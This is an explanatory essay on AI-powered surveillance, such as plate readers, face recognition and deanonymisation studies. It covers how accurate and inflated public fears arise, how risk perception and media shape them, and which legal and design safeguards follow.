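# How accurate and inflated public fears of AI surveillance shape the safeguards that follow

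## What AI surveillance is, what people fear from it and what safeguards exist

AI surveillance is the use of software to monitor people at a scale human watchers could not manage. The software may recognize people and objects, search or link records, or draw inferences from them. Examples include cameras that read the license plate of every passing car and programs that compare a face in a crowd with millions of stored photographs. States opened letters, kept card files and paid informants long before computers existed. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems support authoritarian government, identifies what is new as a sharp reduction in the money and labour that large-scale surveillance requires.

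Many people find AI surveillance alarming. Some of their fears are based on documented facts and others on exaggeration, and legislators, courts and companies have had to respond to both.

### What AI adds to older monitoring

For a long time, privacy in public places depended mostly on how expensive it was to follow someone. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a US Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what it would cost federal agents to secretly track one car for 28 days, counting wages and running costs but not equipment. A team of five cars costs $275 an hour. A GPS device costs $0.36 an hour, because agents only need to fit it and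 remove it, and the cheapest phone company would supply a customer's location for about $0.04 an hour. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a tenfold fall in cost as the point where a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, though they admitted that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

None of that needed AI. The figures also leave out the cost of going through the data afterwards, which is the part AI makes cheap.

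In the most familiar case, identification, police have a photograph of a thief and want a name. The law professor Andrew Ferguson explains how the tools work in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*. A plate reader turns a picture of a license plate into letters and numbers, which police can look up in a list of owners. Face recognition software turns a face into a set of measurements, compares them with stored "faceprints" and returns close matches. ROC (2025), an American vendor, reported that its software searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds in a US government test.

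Software can also search footage that nobody has watched. An analyst can ask for every white van or red hat and trace each one back in time from camera to camera. According to experts in Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026), software can now review hours of footage in minutes.

Linking means joining records that carry no common label, such as an anonymous forum account and a professional profile. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had published links to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the direct identifiers and gave an AI agent a summary of each person and access to web search. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes,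 where a human investigator might need hours. The paper acknowledges that people who link their accounts openly are easier to find than most pseudonymous users, so the success rate would probably be lower outside the study. It also stresses that the agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the difference is that the search is now cheaper.

Inference goes further, to things the record does not state, such as a writer's city or income. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), language models of that time inferred such traits from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy, at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and in a 240th of the time. Intentions are harder to infer. Developers have trained software on videos of fights to flag assaults, but Ferguson warns that matching behaviour is more prone to error, because only context distinguishes an assault from a bear hug.

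The four abilities are much more powerful when combined. KQED's *Flock Is Catching Flak* describes how hundreds of American police departments have a "real-time crime center", a room that gathers data from cameras, plate readers and other sensors, and how many of these centers now run on AI software that lets officers watch a whole city from one place. The police oversight board in Berkeley, California (Berkeley PAB, 2026) examined products from a single vendor that together could identify a car by its plate, pull up footage from nearby cameras and send a drone after it. The board knew of no assessment of the products in combination.

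### Four claims in one fear

A fear of surveillance usually comes as a single statement, but it bundles together four claims:

- The capability claim concerns what a system can do.
- The use claim concerns who is actually using it, on whom and for what.
- The harm claim concerns what damage results, to how many people and how badly.
- The forecast claim concerns where present practice will lead.

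Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Schneier on Security's July 2026 essay, *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, makes all four. It says that AI can now read the contents of messages and answer questions about a person's movements, work that once took human analysts (capability), and that the US Department of Homeland Security is expanding its use of face recognition and social media monitoring against immigrants, journalists and protesters (use). It also says that people who feel watched censor themselves (harm), and predicts that the systems will soon catch and fine every jaywalker on the spot and that social progress will become impossible (forecast). A reader could accept the first two claims and reject the last without contradiction. The essay cites a report for the claim about Homeland Security but supports its forecast with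 argument, and it acknowledges that the technology has no real historical precursors.

Survey answers suggest that, when a question invites it, people distinguish what a surveillance tool can do from how it is used. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, describes an American survey on license plate readers. Almost 80% of respondents supported using the readers to track a vehicle that police suspected of involvement in a crime, but fewer than 30% supported using the same readers to identify the owners of vehicles at voting locations.

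### Taking one sentence apart

Consider the sentence "police can track anyone with AI cameras".

The claim that AI surveillance can follow anyone depends on both its accuracy and its reach. Laboratory scores give some evidence of accuracy, but NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), the US government's standard accuracy test, used mainly portraits taken under reasonably controlled conditions. Ferguson notes that lighting, angle and poor video make matching on street footage less reliable. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in one case out of four, AI models could not identify basic details in body camera recordings, such as whether an officer had drawn a gun. Reach varies by city. Chicago has linked more than 32,000 cameras, while other cities cover little beyond the centre. Volunteers had mapped more than 130,000 plate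 readers across the country by August 2026, according to MPR News' *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026), but a plate reader photographs the backs of cars, so somebody still has to establish who was driving. Police in a well-equipped city can often follow a car and sometimes a person, so the claim that they can follow anyone is too strong.

The best evidence for the claim about how police use plate readers is the log of searches that the system keeps. Techdirt describes an analysis of such logs by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Between June 2024 and October 2025, more than 80 agencies searched a national plate reader network using stereotyping terms for Romani people, in many instances without mentioning any suspected crime. R Street's *Forget the Singularity*, an opinion piece from 2026, cites 28 cases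 like that of a Californian officer accused of using plate data to follow his mistress. This is solid evidence that misuse happens, but not that police look up the average driver. People who argue about whether police "track" drivers also often mean different things by the word. Some mean that plate readers record every car that passes, and others mean that officers search for a particular car, which they do for comparatively few.

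Testing the claim of harm requires counts of people harmed, and these are scarce. R Street gives figures from an official audit of two months of stolen-car alerts in Los Angeles. The car was stolen in 337 cases. In another 161, the plate matched the alert but the car turned out not to be stolen. These 161 cases look more like errors in the list of stolen cars, since officers had confirmed that the plates matched, though R Street treats them as a failure of the cameras' accuracy. Either kind of error can lead police to stop a driver by mistake, but the distinction matters to lawmakers because a better camera would not fix errors in the list. Measuring quieter harms, such as people staying away from a protest or a clinic, requires different evidence, like attendance before and after the cameras went up or surveys that ask what people have stopped doing.

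The sentence contains no explicit forecast, though many listeners will add one ("and soon they will track everyone"). Trends in cameras and contracts help to test that forecast, as does any record of function creep, the spread of a system from its approved purpose to others. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. By August, about 100 American cities had switched off plate readers, rejected them or cancelled contracts, according to a campaign group. But the chief executive of Flock Safety, the vendor at the centre of the dispute, told NPR that the company would gain seven times as many customers that year as it lost.

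### Accurate, inflated and mixed fears

A fear is accurate if the available evidence supports its main claims. It is inflated if at least one main claim is false, unsupported or greatly exaggerated. An inflated fear is mixed if the evidence supports at least one of its other main claims, and many public fears are probably mixed.

An inflated claim about a surveillance tool's capability, use or harm is very little evidence that the other claims about it are inflated. Someone who believes that face recognition never fails is wrong about its capability but may still be right to fear it. Ferguson reports several false arrests that followed from its use, and they happened because the software is less reliable than its reputation suggests. The experiments of Lermen and colleagues support the claim that AI can unmask some anonymous accounts cheaply, but a person who concludes that strangers have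 already unmasked most of them has gone well past the evidence on use and harm.

A suspicion can be true even if no evidence supports it. An agency that keeps no logs will produce no evidence of misuse, whatever its officers do, so a count of proven cases is not enough to judge a suspicion about it.

### The main safeguards

*Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (Ferguson, 2022) groups the possible responses to police surveillance technology into trusting the police, banning the technology, and regulating it through rules, audits and legal reform. Regulation takes the most varied forms in practice. A safeguard here means any rule or design choice that limits surveillance.

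| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ban: a rule forbids a technology or one use of it | Lawful use by every body the rule covers | Use by bodies outside the rule, or of a similar tool its wording misses |
| Moratorium: a ban with an end date | New use while lawmakers study the matter | Anything after it expires |
| Warrant: a judge must approve a search beforehand | Searches without stated grounds | The collection and storage of the data |
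| Retention limit: the operator must delete data after a set time | Searches far into a person's past | Misuse before deletion, and copies already passed on |
| Accuracy test: someone measures the system's errors | Reliance on systems that fail | Harmful use of a system that works |
| Audit: someone reviews how staff used the system | Misuse that leaves a trace, if a reviewer looks | Misuse behind a plausible search reason |
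| Disclosure: the operator must reveal that it uses the system | Secret adoption | Open use that people dislike |
| Right to sue: an injured person can go to court | Practices that become too expensive to continue | Harm that the victim never discovers |
| Design change: the maker alters what the product collects or allows | Misuse of data that no longer exists | Collection by other products |

*Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three on June 29, 2026, involved two of these safeguards, a warrant requirement and a change in product design. Police investigating a robbery had used a warrant to get data from Google on phones within 150 metres of a Virginia credit union. The Court held that access to such location data is a search, which will normally require a valid warrant. Justice Alito argued in dissent that the case had little future because Google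 now kept location histories on users' phones instead of its own servers, so a similar warrant would find nothing there. This design change arguably protects Google's users more than the ruling does. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), from the UNC School of Government, points out that many other apps, such as Starbucks's, still collect location data. Customers of those companies depend mainly on the warrant requirement for protection.

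Bans and cancelled contracts, which seem the most complete safeguards, can make it harder for police to find suspects. Austin, Texas, ended its plate reader contract in June 2025. The following May, after a shooting spree, its mayor said the technology could have helped police find three suspects sooner, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). A city can also end one contract and continue the practice, as Denver did when it dropped one vendor and signed with a rival.

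It is hard to measure how well audits work. Flock has cited the arrests of officers as proof that its audit tool works, but the ACLU, the American civil liberties group, replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool might be catching 95 percent of them or 5 percent. Disclosure and approval rules often take effect when a city spends money, and EFF describes how vendors, federal agencies and wealthy donors give police surveillance tools for "free", which lets police acquire them without local oversight.

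### What counts as an outcome

A governance outcome is whatever institutions do about a surveillance system after people begin to fear it. More than a dozen American states have passed laws on face recognition, drones or plate readers, Stateline reports, though no consistent national framework exists. Other outcomes include court orders, contracts that a city signs, amends or cancels, and changes in company policy, such as Flock's decision in August 2026 to keep its data for a shorter time.

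Cases where no law followed also need to be counted, because looking only at fears that ended in a law would suggest that fear produces laws. Ferguson found no federal, state or local statute that regulates real-time crime centers, and he told NPR that such integrated systems raise far more privacy concerns than plate readers alone. The centers have drawn almost no large-scale protest.

That contrast raises the question of whether the accuracy of a fear affects which safeguard institutions choose, how well it fits and how long it lasts. A safeguard fits if it addresses the part of the fear that was true. If the problem is officers searching for their former partners, a warrant rule or a serious audit fits, and an accuracy test does nothing. An accuracy test fits better if the problem is a faulty list of stolen cars, as long as the test covers the list as well as the camera.

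The accuracy of a public fear may matter less than one would hope, because elections, budgets, lawsuits and a well-timed scandal can all lead to a rule, whatever the fear's merits. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at EFF, attributes the anger at license plate readers to their visibility. Once residents know what the cameras look like, he told NPR, they notice how many there are. Residents cannot see software that runs in a police command room.

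## How people judge surveillance risk and how their fear reaches lawmakers

People usually judge how dangerous a technology is before they see conclusive evidence. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what people base these judgments on, and the findings help explain why people protest against license plate readers but hardly ever against the command rooms behind them.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and the demand for rules

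Psychologists usually study how people judge risk with a method called the psychometric paradigm. As the review *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes it, researchers show people a list of hazards and ask how risky and how acceptable each one is, how much regulation it needs and what characteristics it has. In an influential 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and how much they dread it.

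The researchers average the answers to give each hazard a profile of scores, then run a factor analysis, which groups characteristics that rise and fall together into a few underlying factors. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which summarized a decade of such studies, focused on two factors. A hazard scores high on dread if people feel they cannot control it, expect it to kill or to end in catastrophe, and think its risks and benefits fall on different people. It scores high on unfamiliarity (Slovic's word was "unknown") if the danger is new, invisible, slow to appear or poorly understood by science.

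The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Unfamiliarity was less closely linked to both. Experts' risk ratings closely followed expected deaths, which were a poor guide to lay opinion. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while experts ranked it twentieth. Lay people could estimate annual deaths fairly well when Slovic's team asked for them, so the gap arose because they meant more than deaths by "risk", not because they were ignorant of the death toll.

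Recent evidence supports dread as a factor in risk perception better than it supports unfamiliarity. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings for 1,004 risks, far more than any earlier study. The main factor resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought a hazard was. The second factor explained only slightly more of the variation in the ratings than the third or fourth, and newness was tied to the first factor at least as closely as to the second. All nine ratings together predicted about 82% of the variation in perceived risk. Because the ratings were averaged for each hazard, they show which hazards people fear more but reveal little about why one person is more afraid than another.

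AI surveillance only partly fits this scheme. Three of the nine questions that Hussain and his co-authors asked are about death, and surveillance seldom kills anyone directly. It would probably score high on most of the others. People who walk past a camera have not chosen to be identified, cannot control what happens to the recording and usually cannot tell whether software is analysing it. The risks are also uneven, since police search for some groups more than others. Surveillance may therefore arouse considerable dread without the deaths that normally accompany it, though this is an inference from the scheme, not a measurement.

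*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) provides the nearest measurement, which is of overall risk. In the study, 1,100 people in Germany each rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade, and the average ratings were expressed as percentages above or below neutral. "AI supervises our private life" scored 67.1% for risk, second only to misuse by criminals (68.4%) and slightly above AI that determines warfare (66.4%). It was also the third most negatively rated statement overall. These ratings partly reflect the wording, which does not specify who is watching or why, and few people would welcome supervision of their private life in the abstract. Across all 71 statements, perceived benefit explained whether people viewed a development favourably better than perceived risk did, which suggests that people will view a surveillance tool much more favourably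 if it has an obvious use.

### How a fear grows

Most people hear about a surveillance system's failures but never experience them. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) uses a model from communications theory to describe how information about a risk changes as it spreads. Signals pass through "stations" such as scientists, agencies, news media, campaign groups and friends. Each station drops part of the message, adds its own interpretation and sends the result on. In a second stage, people and institutions respond, and their responses (lost sales, lawsuits, new rules) have consequences that set off further signals.

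The paper says a risk can seem larger depending on how much information there is about it, how much people dispute that information, how dramatic it is and what symbols are attached to it. An event also has "signal value", the paper's term for what the event seems to foretell. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because everyone understands trains, whereas a small accident at a nuclear reactor suggests that nobody is in control. By the same reasoning, one mistaken arrest after a false face match may alarm people more than many ordinary mistaken arrests.

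The main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation and greater public opposition to nuclear power. Safeguards adopted in response to alarm can fail to address a hazard or make it worse. After the accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, which may have added to the danger because shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

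Social processes can also weaken public concern about a serious hazard, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples are indoor radon and smoking, which drew comparatively little public interest. Media can also reduce concern about surveillance. Biały and colleagues describe a representative 2020 survey of Americans in which people who watched more television, especially crime programmes, were more supportive of police use of face recognition. News consumption made little difference. The survey does not establish whether crime shows persuade viewers or attract people who already trust the police, but it suggests that media attention does not always increase fear.

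The 1988 paper provides limited evidence because it illustrates what it calls a "fledgling conceptual framework" with examples but doesn't test it. Renn and others tested parts of the framework in 1992 on 128 hazard events and found that public reactions followed the number of people exposed more closely than the number hurt. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found many studies of what people think about AI's risks but little systematic research on how they form those views.

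Kasperson and colleagues also deny that there is any "true" risk for society to distort. This goes too far for some claims about surveillance, since whether an agency ran a particular search is a matter of fact, however the public hears about it. Their view is more persuasive for harm, because how much it matters that a camera recorded someone's visit to a clinic depends partly on what people value.

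Amplification describes how claims spread, but *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, proposes a reason why some keep gaining momentum. People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who hears several neighbours repeat a claim may reasonably treat that as evidence and repeat it too. Others doubt the claim but stay quiet to avoid seeming callous or eccentric. The next listener then hears what sounds like many independent opinions, although most come from the same few sources. Kuran and Sunstein call the activists, journalists and companies that deliberately start or feed this process "availability entrepreneurs".

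Decent evidence supports the separate parts. Kasperson and colleagues cite research in which people's estimates of the main causes of death followed the amount of newspaper coverage. In a 1997 experiment by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, people took turns drawing a ball and guessing aloud which of two urns it came from. Participants often copied the earlier guesses even when their own ball suggested the other urn.

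The evidence that whole cascades produce laws is weaker, because it consists of case histories. Kuran and Sunstein discuss Love Canal, the chemical dump in New York State that led to the Superfund clean-up law of 1980, and Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples that its maker withdrew in 1989 after a television report. They chose cases where they believed the public had overreacted, but people still dispute whether it had. Like the campaigners, the US Environmental Protection Agency regarded Alar as a probable cause of cancer, though it estimated a smaller risk. Cascades can also spread true claims, such as an accurate report about police searches.

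In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein added that people feeling a strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. His best evidence came from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. To avoid losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the amount by only $3.

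The German ratings may show this neglect of probability in attitudes to AI. How likely people thought each of the 71 developments was had no significant relationship with how risky they thought it was. But respondents may have taken "risk" to mean how bad the development would be if it happened, in which case their answers were sensible. Neglect is also harder to establish for surveillance. The experimenters told their participants the odds of a shock, but no one has published the odds that an officer will misuse a plate search, so people can hardly be neglecting them.

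Slovic viewed lay people's judgments of risk more favorably than Sunstein did. He argued that the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments leave out, such as whether people consented and whether the burden is fair. In 2006, Dan Kahan, Slovic and others argued that much of what Sunstein treated as error expresses people's values. Experts have leanings too. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts saw less risk in AI than the German public did and gave risk less weight relative to benefit.

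This reply is a strong one for surveillance, because lack of consent and unfair treatment are a large part of the harm and not just a reason to feel differently about it. But it defends only claims about how much a harm matters, not mistaken claims about what a system can do or who is using it. For example, someone who believes that officers watch every camera in the city around the clock is wrong about the facts, and an appeal to values won't correct that.

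### Support depends on the purpose

If people judge surveillance partly by their values, their judgments should change with its purpose even when the technology stays the same. Kugler (2023) tested this in three surveys of American adults, reported in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition*. In the first, 958 people rated how comfortable they were with each of 15 short scenarios, presented in random order. A survey firm had matched the sample to the census by age, sex, region, education and race.

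| Government use of face recognition | Somewhat or very comfortable |
|---|---|
| Searching all of a city's cameras live for a missing child | over 80% |
| Identifying a murder suspect from driver's license photos | over 78% |
| Watching live airport cameras for known security threats | 77.6% |
| Checking who enters a high school | 72% |
| Identifying a car thief from a still image | 71.8% |
| Searching all of a city's cameras live for the same car thief | 68.5% |
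| Identifying a witness to a murder | 62.9% |
| Scanning a marathon crowd for people with outstanding warrants | 53.9% |
| Identifying people at a show in a park, a political rally or a support group | under 40% in each case |

The most telling example is the show in the park, where the city identified the audience at a free performance and later sent them requests for donations and advertisements for other shows. This use would have scored low on expected damage, since nobody lost their freedom or their job and the money would have gone to free public entertainment, but most respondents were uncomfortable with it. Respondents also disliked a camera system that mailed fines to jaywalkers, a milder version of the future that Schneier on Security predicted.

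Respondents were surprisingly relaxed about the scale of a search. To find one car thief in a live search, software has to examine the face of everyone who passes a public camera, which was too expensive before AI. Yet support for the live search was only 3.3 percentage points lower than for identifying the same thief from a photograph. In the third survey (642 people), Kugler added a search that mapped a suspect's movements over the previous week. On a scale from 1 to 4, average comfort was 2.94 for identification, 2.84 for finding the suspect's present location and 2.83 for mapping the whole week. The distinctions that lawyers and privacy groups consider very important made little difference to respondents. However, every scenario involved a detective looking for a suspect in a real crime, and none involved an officer looking for a former partner.

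Kugler's second survey, of 608 people, tested whether people are comfortable with face recognition because they overestimate how well it works. Some participants read that it was highly accurate on good photographs, and others read that it still made errors, especially with women and ethnic minorities. Both accounts were true but one-sided. In the first group, 3% thought the technology was not very effective, compared with about a quarter of the second. The text had much less effect on their comfort, and majorities still accepted most of the uses. A campaign that concentrates on error rates may therefore correct beliefs about how well the technology works without changing many people's minds about its use.

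People may accept a system without wanting to use it. Given a choice, three quarters of Kugler's respondents would use face recognition at airport customs to avoid a 25-minute queue, but only about a third would use it to check in at a hospital or to file their taxes. Respondents who scored higher on deference to authority were more comfortable overall, while race and gender did not predict overall comfort.

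The contrast between tracking a suspect's car and identifying cars at polling places comes from a 2024 American survey by Boudreaux and others, which Biały and colleagues summarize. The survey found that support for other tools also depended on their purpose. Almost 70% of respondents supported tracking the phone of someone who seemed likely to commit a crime, but more people opposed than supported tracking phones at protests or voting locations. More than 80% accepted software that assesses risk in an emergency such as a hurricane. Fewer than 45% accepted it for predicting whether someone might commit a violent crime, and 36% accepted it for predicting violations of immigration law.

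In the same survey, fewer than a quarter of respondents said that they trusted the government's use of face recognition. This does not contradict Kugler's results, because these respondents were asked about government in general, while Kugler's were asked about a detective investigating a murder. A police chief and a civil liberties group can each cite a majority to the city council, and a lawmaker who sees only one of the two polls will get a misleading impression of what voters want.

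Acceptance of face recognition also varies widely between countries. Biały and colleagues report a 2019 survey in which acceptance was 67% in China, 50% in the United States, 48% in Britain and 38% in Germany. In all four countries, people who expected the technology to improve security were more likely to accept it.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about AI regulation for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulations. The researchers randomly varied each regulation's aim (people's safety or innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and level (national or international) to isolate the effect of each feature. Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times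 the gap on the other two features. The preference was just as clear when the proposal concerned AI in policing, and people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable held it more strongly. In China the difference was not statistically significant.

For policing, respondents also preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms. This preference offers limited reassurance because the government would be writing rules for its own police. The experiment did not offer a warrant requirement, a data retention limit or a ban, so it shows that people wanted safety but not which safeguard they would choose.

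*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. The paper analyses the answers with a Bayesian network, a model that maps which answers help to predict which others. In this model, fear that AI would become uncontrollable explained 87.7% of the variation in opinions on whether the planned European rules were strict enough, but only 0.4% of the variation in support for having legal requirements at all. That support left little variation to explain, because the model put it at 73% even among people who thought the European rules too strict.

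Fear may thus affect how strict people want a rule to be more than whether they want one. The finding is about AI in general, and the survey's coding grouped worries about surveillance with those about misinformation. A single set of interviews also cannot show whether the fear came first, because people may become afraid when they already think the law is weak.

### From opinion to legislation

These surveys record which of a researcher's listed options people would accept on the day they answered. Because none of the surveys covered legislatures, they cannot show that any lawmaker knew or cared about these views. Support for regulation is also too steady to explain much by itself. If nine in ten people want rules both in years when a law passes and in years when none does, something else must determine when laws pass.

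Public fear may reach lawmakers through a focusing event, a concept that the political scientist Thomas Birkland developed in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests that worse is possible, and comes to the attention of the public and policymakers at about the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents using news coverage and testimony to Congress. The response depended heavily on whether an organized group was ready to use the disaster, and could not be predicted from the disaster's size alone. Few such groups were organized around hurricanes, which tended to bring relief money but little debate about policy. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups were already organized, and Congress ended a long deadlock by passing the Oil Pollution Act the following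 year.

Surveillance usually grows gradually and out of sight, so it rarely causes the kind of disaster that draws attention. Attention tends to follow a disclosure, such as the 2013 leak about the National Security Agency (NSA), a lawsuit, or a reporter's request for search logs. Legislators then respond when somebody exposes a practice, which may be years after it began, and practices that nobody exposes can continue. This is one reason the severity of a harm may be a poor predictor of when legislators pass a law.

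After a disclosure, lawmakers need a draft law quickly, and advocates often have one ready. Since 2016 the ACLU has offered cities a model ordinance that requires the council to approve a surveillance tool before the police acquire it. Companies and trade groups also write model bills. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, found at least 10,000 bills in American state legislatures over eight years that were almost entirely copied from such models. More than 2,100 of them became law. A model bill saves time and may draw on years of expertise, but its drafters wrote it before the event that gets it passed, so its safeguards may fit the problem they had in mind better than the one that frightened the public.

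Lawmakers pay some attention to public opinion. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) examined 357 shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Where policy changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion in about two thirds of cases, though politicians sometimes lead opinion instead of following it. But Martin Gilens and Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy questions and found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for those of wealthy citizens and organized interests. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most of those questions, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes prevailed.

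Neither study is about surveillance, but both give reason to doubt that polls predict the laws that follow. Lundgren and Tallberg describe a current mismatch in the United States, where respondents preferred safety but the government has emphasized innovation and self-regulation by companies. They also found that people with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did. If lawmakers listen mainly to these people, they will hear weaker demand for safeguards than exists among the public as a whole.

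Warnings that AI could cause human extinction do not appear to distract the public from harms that are happening already, as some critics have argued they do. In three online experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms such as biased decisions, or AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were generally more concerned about the immediate risks, according to Neuroscience News.

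According to SciTechDaily, Hoes concluded that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones. The result is good evidence against the strongest version of the distraction argument, at least for readers of a few headlines. Legislatures differ from individual readers because their committees have a limited number of hearing days. The experiments do not show whether an alarming forecast about AI can push a duller bill on data retention off the agenda.

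### Fear that ends in silence

Fear of surveillance leads some people to be more careful about what they read and say rather than demand a law. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for one in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). He chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs, and tracked their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend before and after an event, in this case the first NSA disclosures in June 2013.

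Views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism had been rising before the disclosures. They then dropped by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure, and continued to decline. Penney found no similar break in views of articles on less sensitive subjects, which makes it less likely that people were simply using Wikipedia less. Interest in terrorism may still have happened to fade at the time of the leaks, and page counts can't be used to determine who stopped reading or what they were thinking. Coincidence is a less convincing explanation, however, because Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker also found a smaller fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

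Reading an encyclopedia article about al-Qaeda was very unlikely to draw police attention. Readers who stayed away may have greatly overestimated the danger, but they still lost the information. Exaggerated beliefs about how surveillance is used can therefore cause real harm, and a secretive agency shares the responsibility because its secrecy leaves people to guess. This harm is also nearly invisible to lawmakers, because a person who decides not to open a page or attend a meeting files no complaint and has no obvious grounds to sue.

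Other people carry on as before because they see no point in resisting. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call this digital resignation, which they define in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019) as wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to. They argue that companies encourage this feeling with vague privacy policies, soothing language and settings that are tiresome to change. They base their argument on corporate practices and do not measure how much resignation those practices cause.

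*The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), an earlier survey by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper, covered 1,506 American internet users. Of these, 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% had come to accept that they had little. The researchers classed the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned. The questions were about marketers, and people may feel differently about police cameras because a city council can vote to remove them.

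Better information did not obviously solve the problem, since people who knew more about how marketers use personal data were more likely to give up their own for a supermarket discount. Marketers often cite such trades as proof that customers are content, and a legislator who hears few complaints could easily draw the same conclusion.

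## How to tell a warranted suspicion from an inflated one

A lack of public proof is weak evidence against a suspicion of secret surveillance, because it could mean either that there is none or that its operators have hidden it well. Police, intelligence agencies and companies hide much of what they do with surveillance tools, sometimes for good reason, since a suspect who learns about a wiretap stops talking. Some people do not complain about a surveillance system because they do not know it exists.

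Missing proof should count at least somewhat against a suspicion, because otherwise nobody would ever have a reason to drop one. Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in debates about conspiracy theories, meaning explanations, true or false, that attribute events to a group acting together in secret. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) gave six examples, including the claims that the virus that causes AIDS came out of biological warfare research, that extraterrestrials mutilate cattle, and that the NSA monitors and records all transatlantic communications. In 2013, documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showed that the agency and its allies had tapped fibre-optic cables on a huge scale. The documents did not show that the NSA monitored and recorded all transatlantic communications, but that suspicion was much closer to the truth than the other two.

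### Popper and Pigden on plots

Karl Popper did much to give conspiracy theories a bad name among intellectuals. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he attacked "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that to explain a social event one must find the people who wanted it and plotted it. His best argument was that many social outcomes are side effects. Someone who looks for a house to buy helps push up house prices, even though buyers want lower prices. Popper accepted that people conspire, but he thought they rarely get what they planned.

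Suppose hundreds of towns each buy cameras to find stolen cars, then accept their vendor's offer to share data. Together they have built a network that can follow a driver across the country, perhaps without anyone planning it. A resident who infers a plot from this real capability would then be mistaken, and might look for a culprit when a rule on sharing data would do more good.

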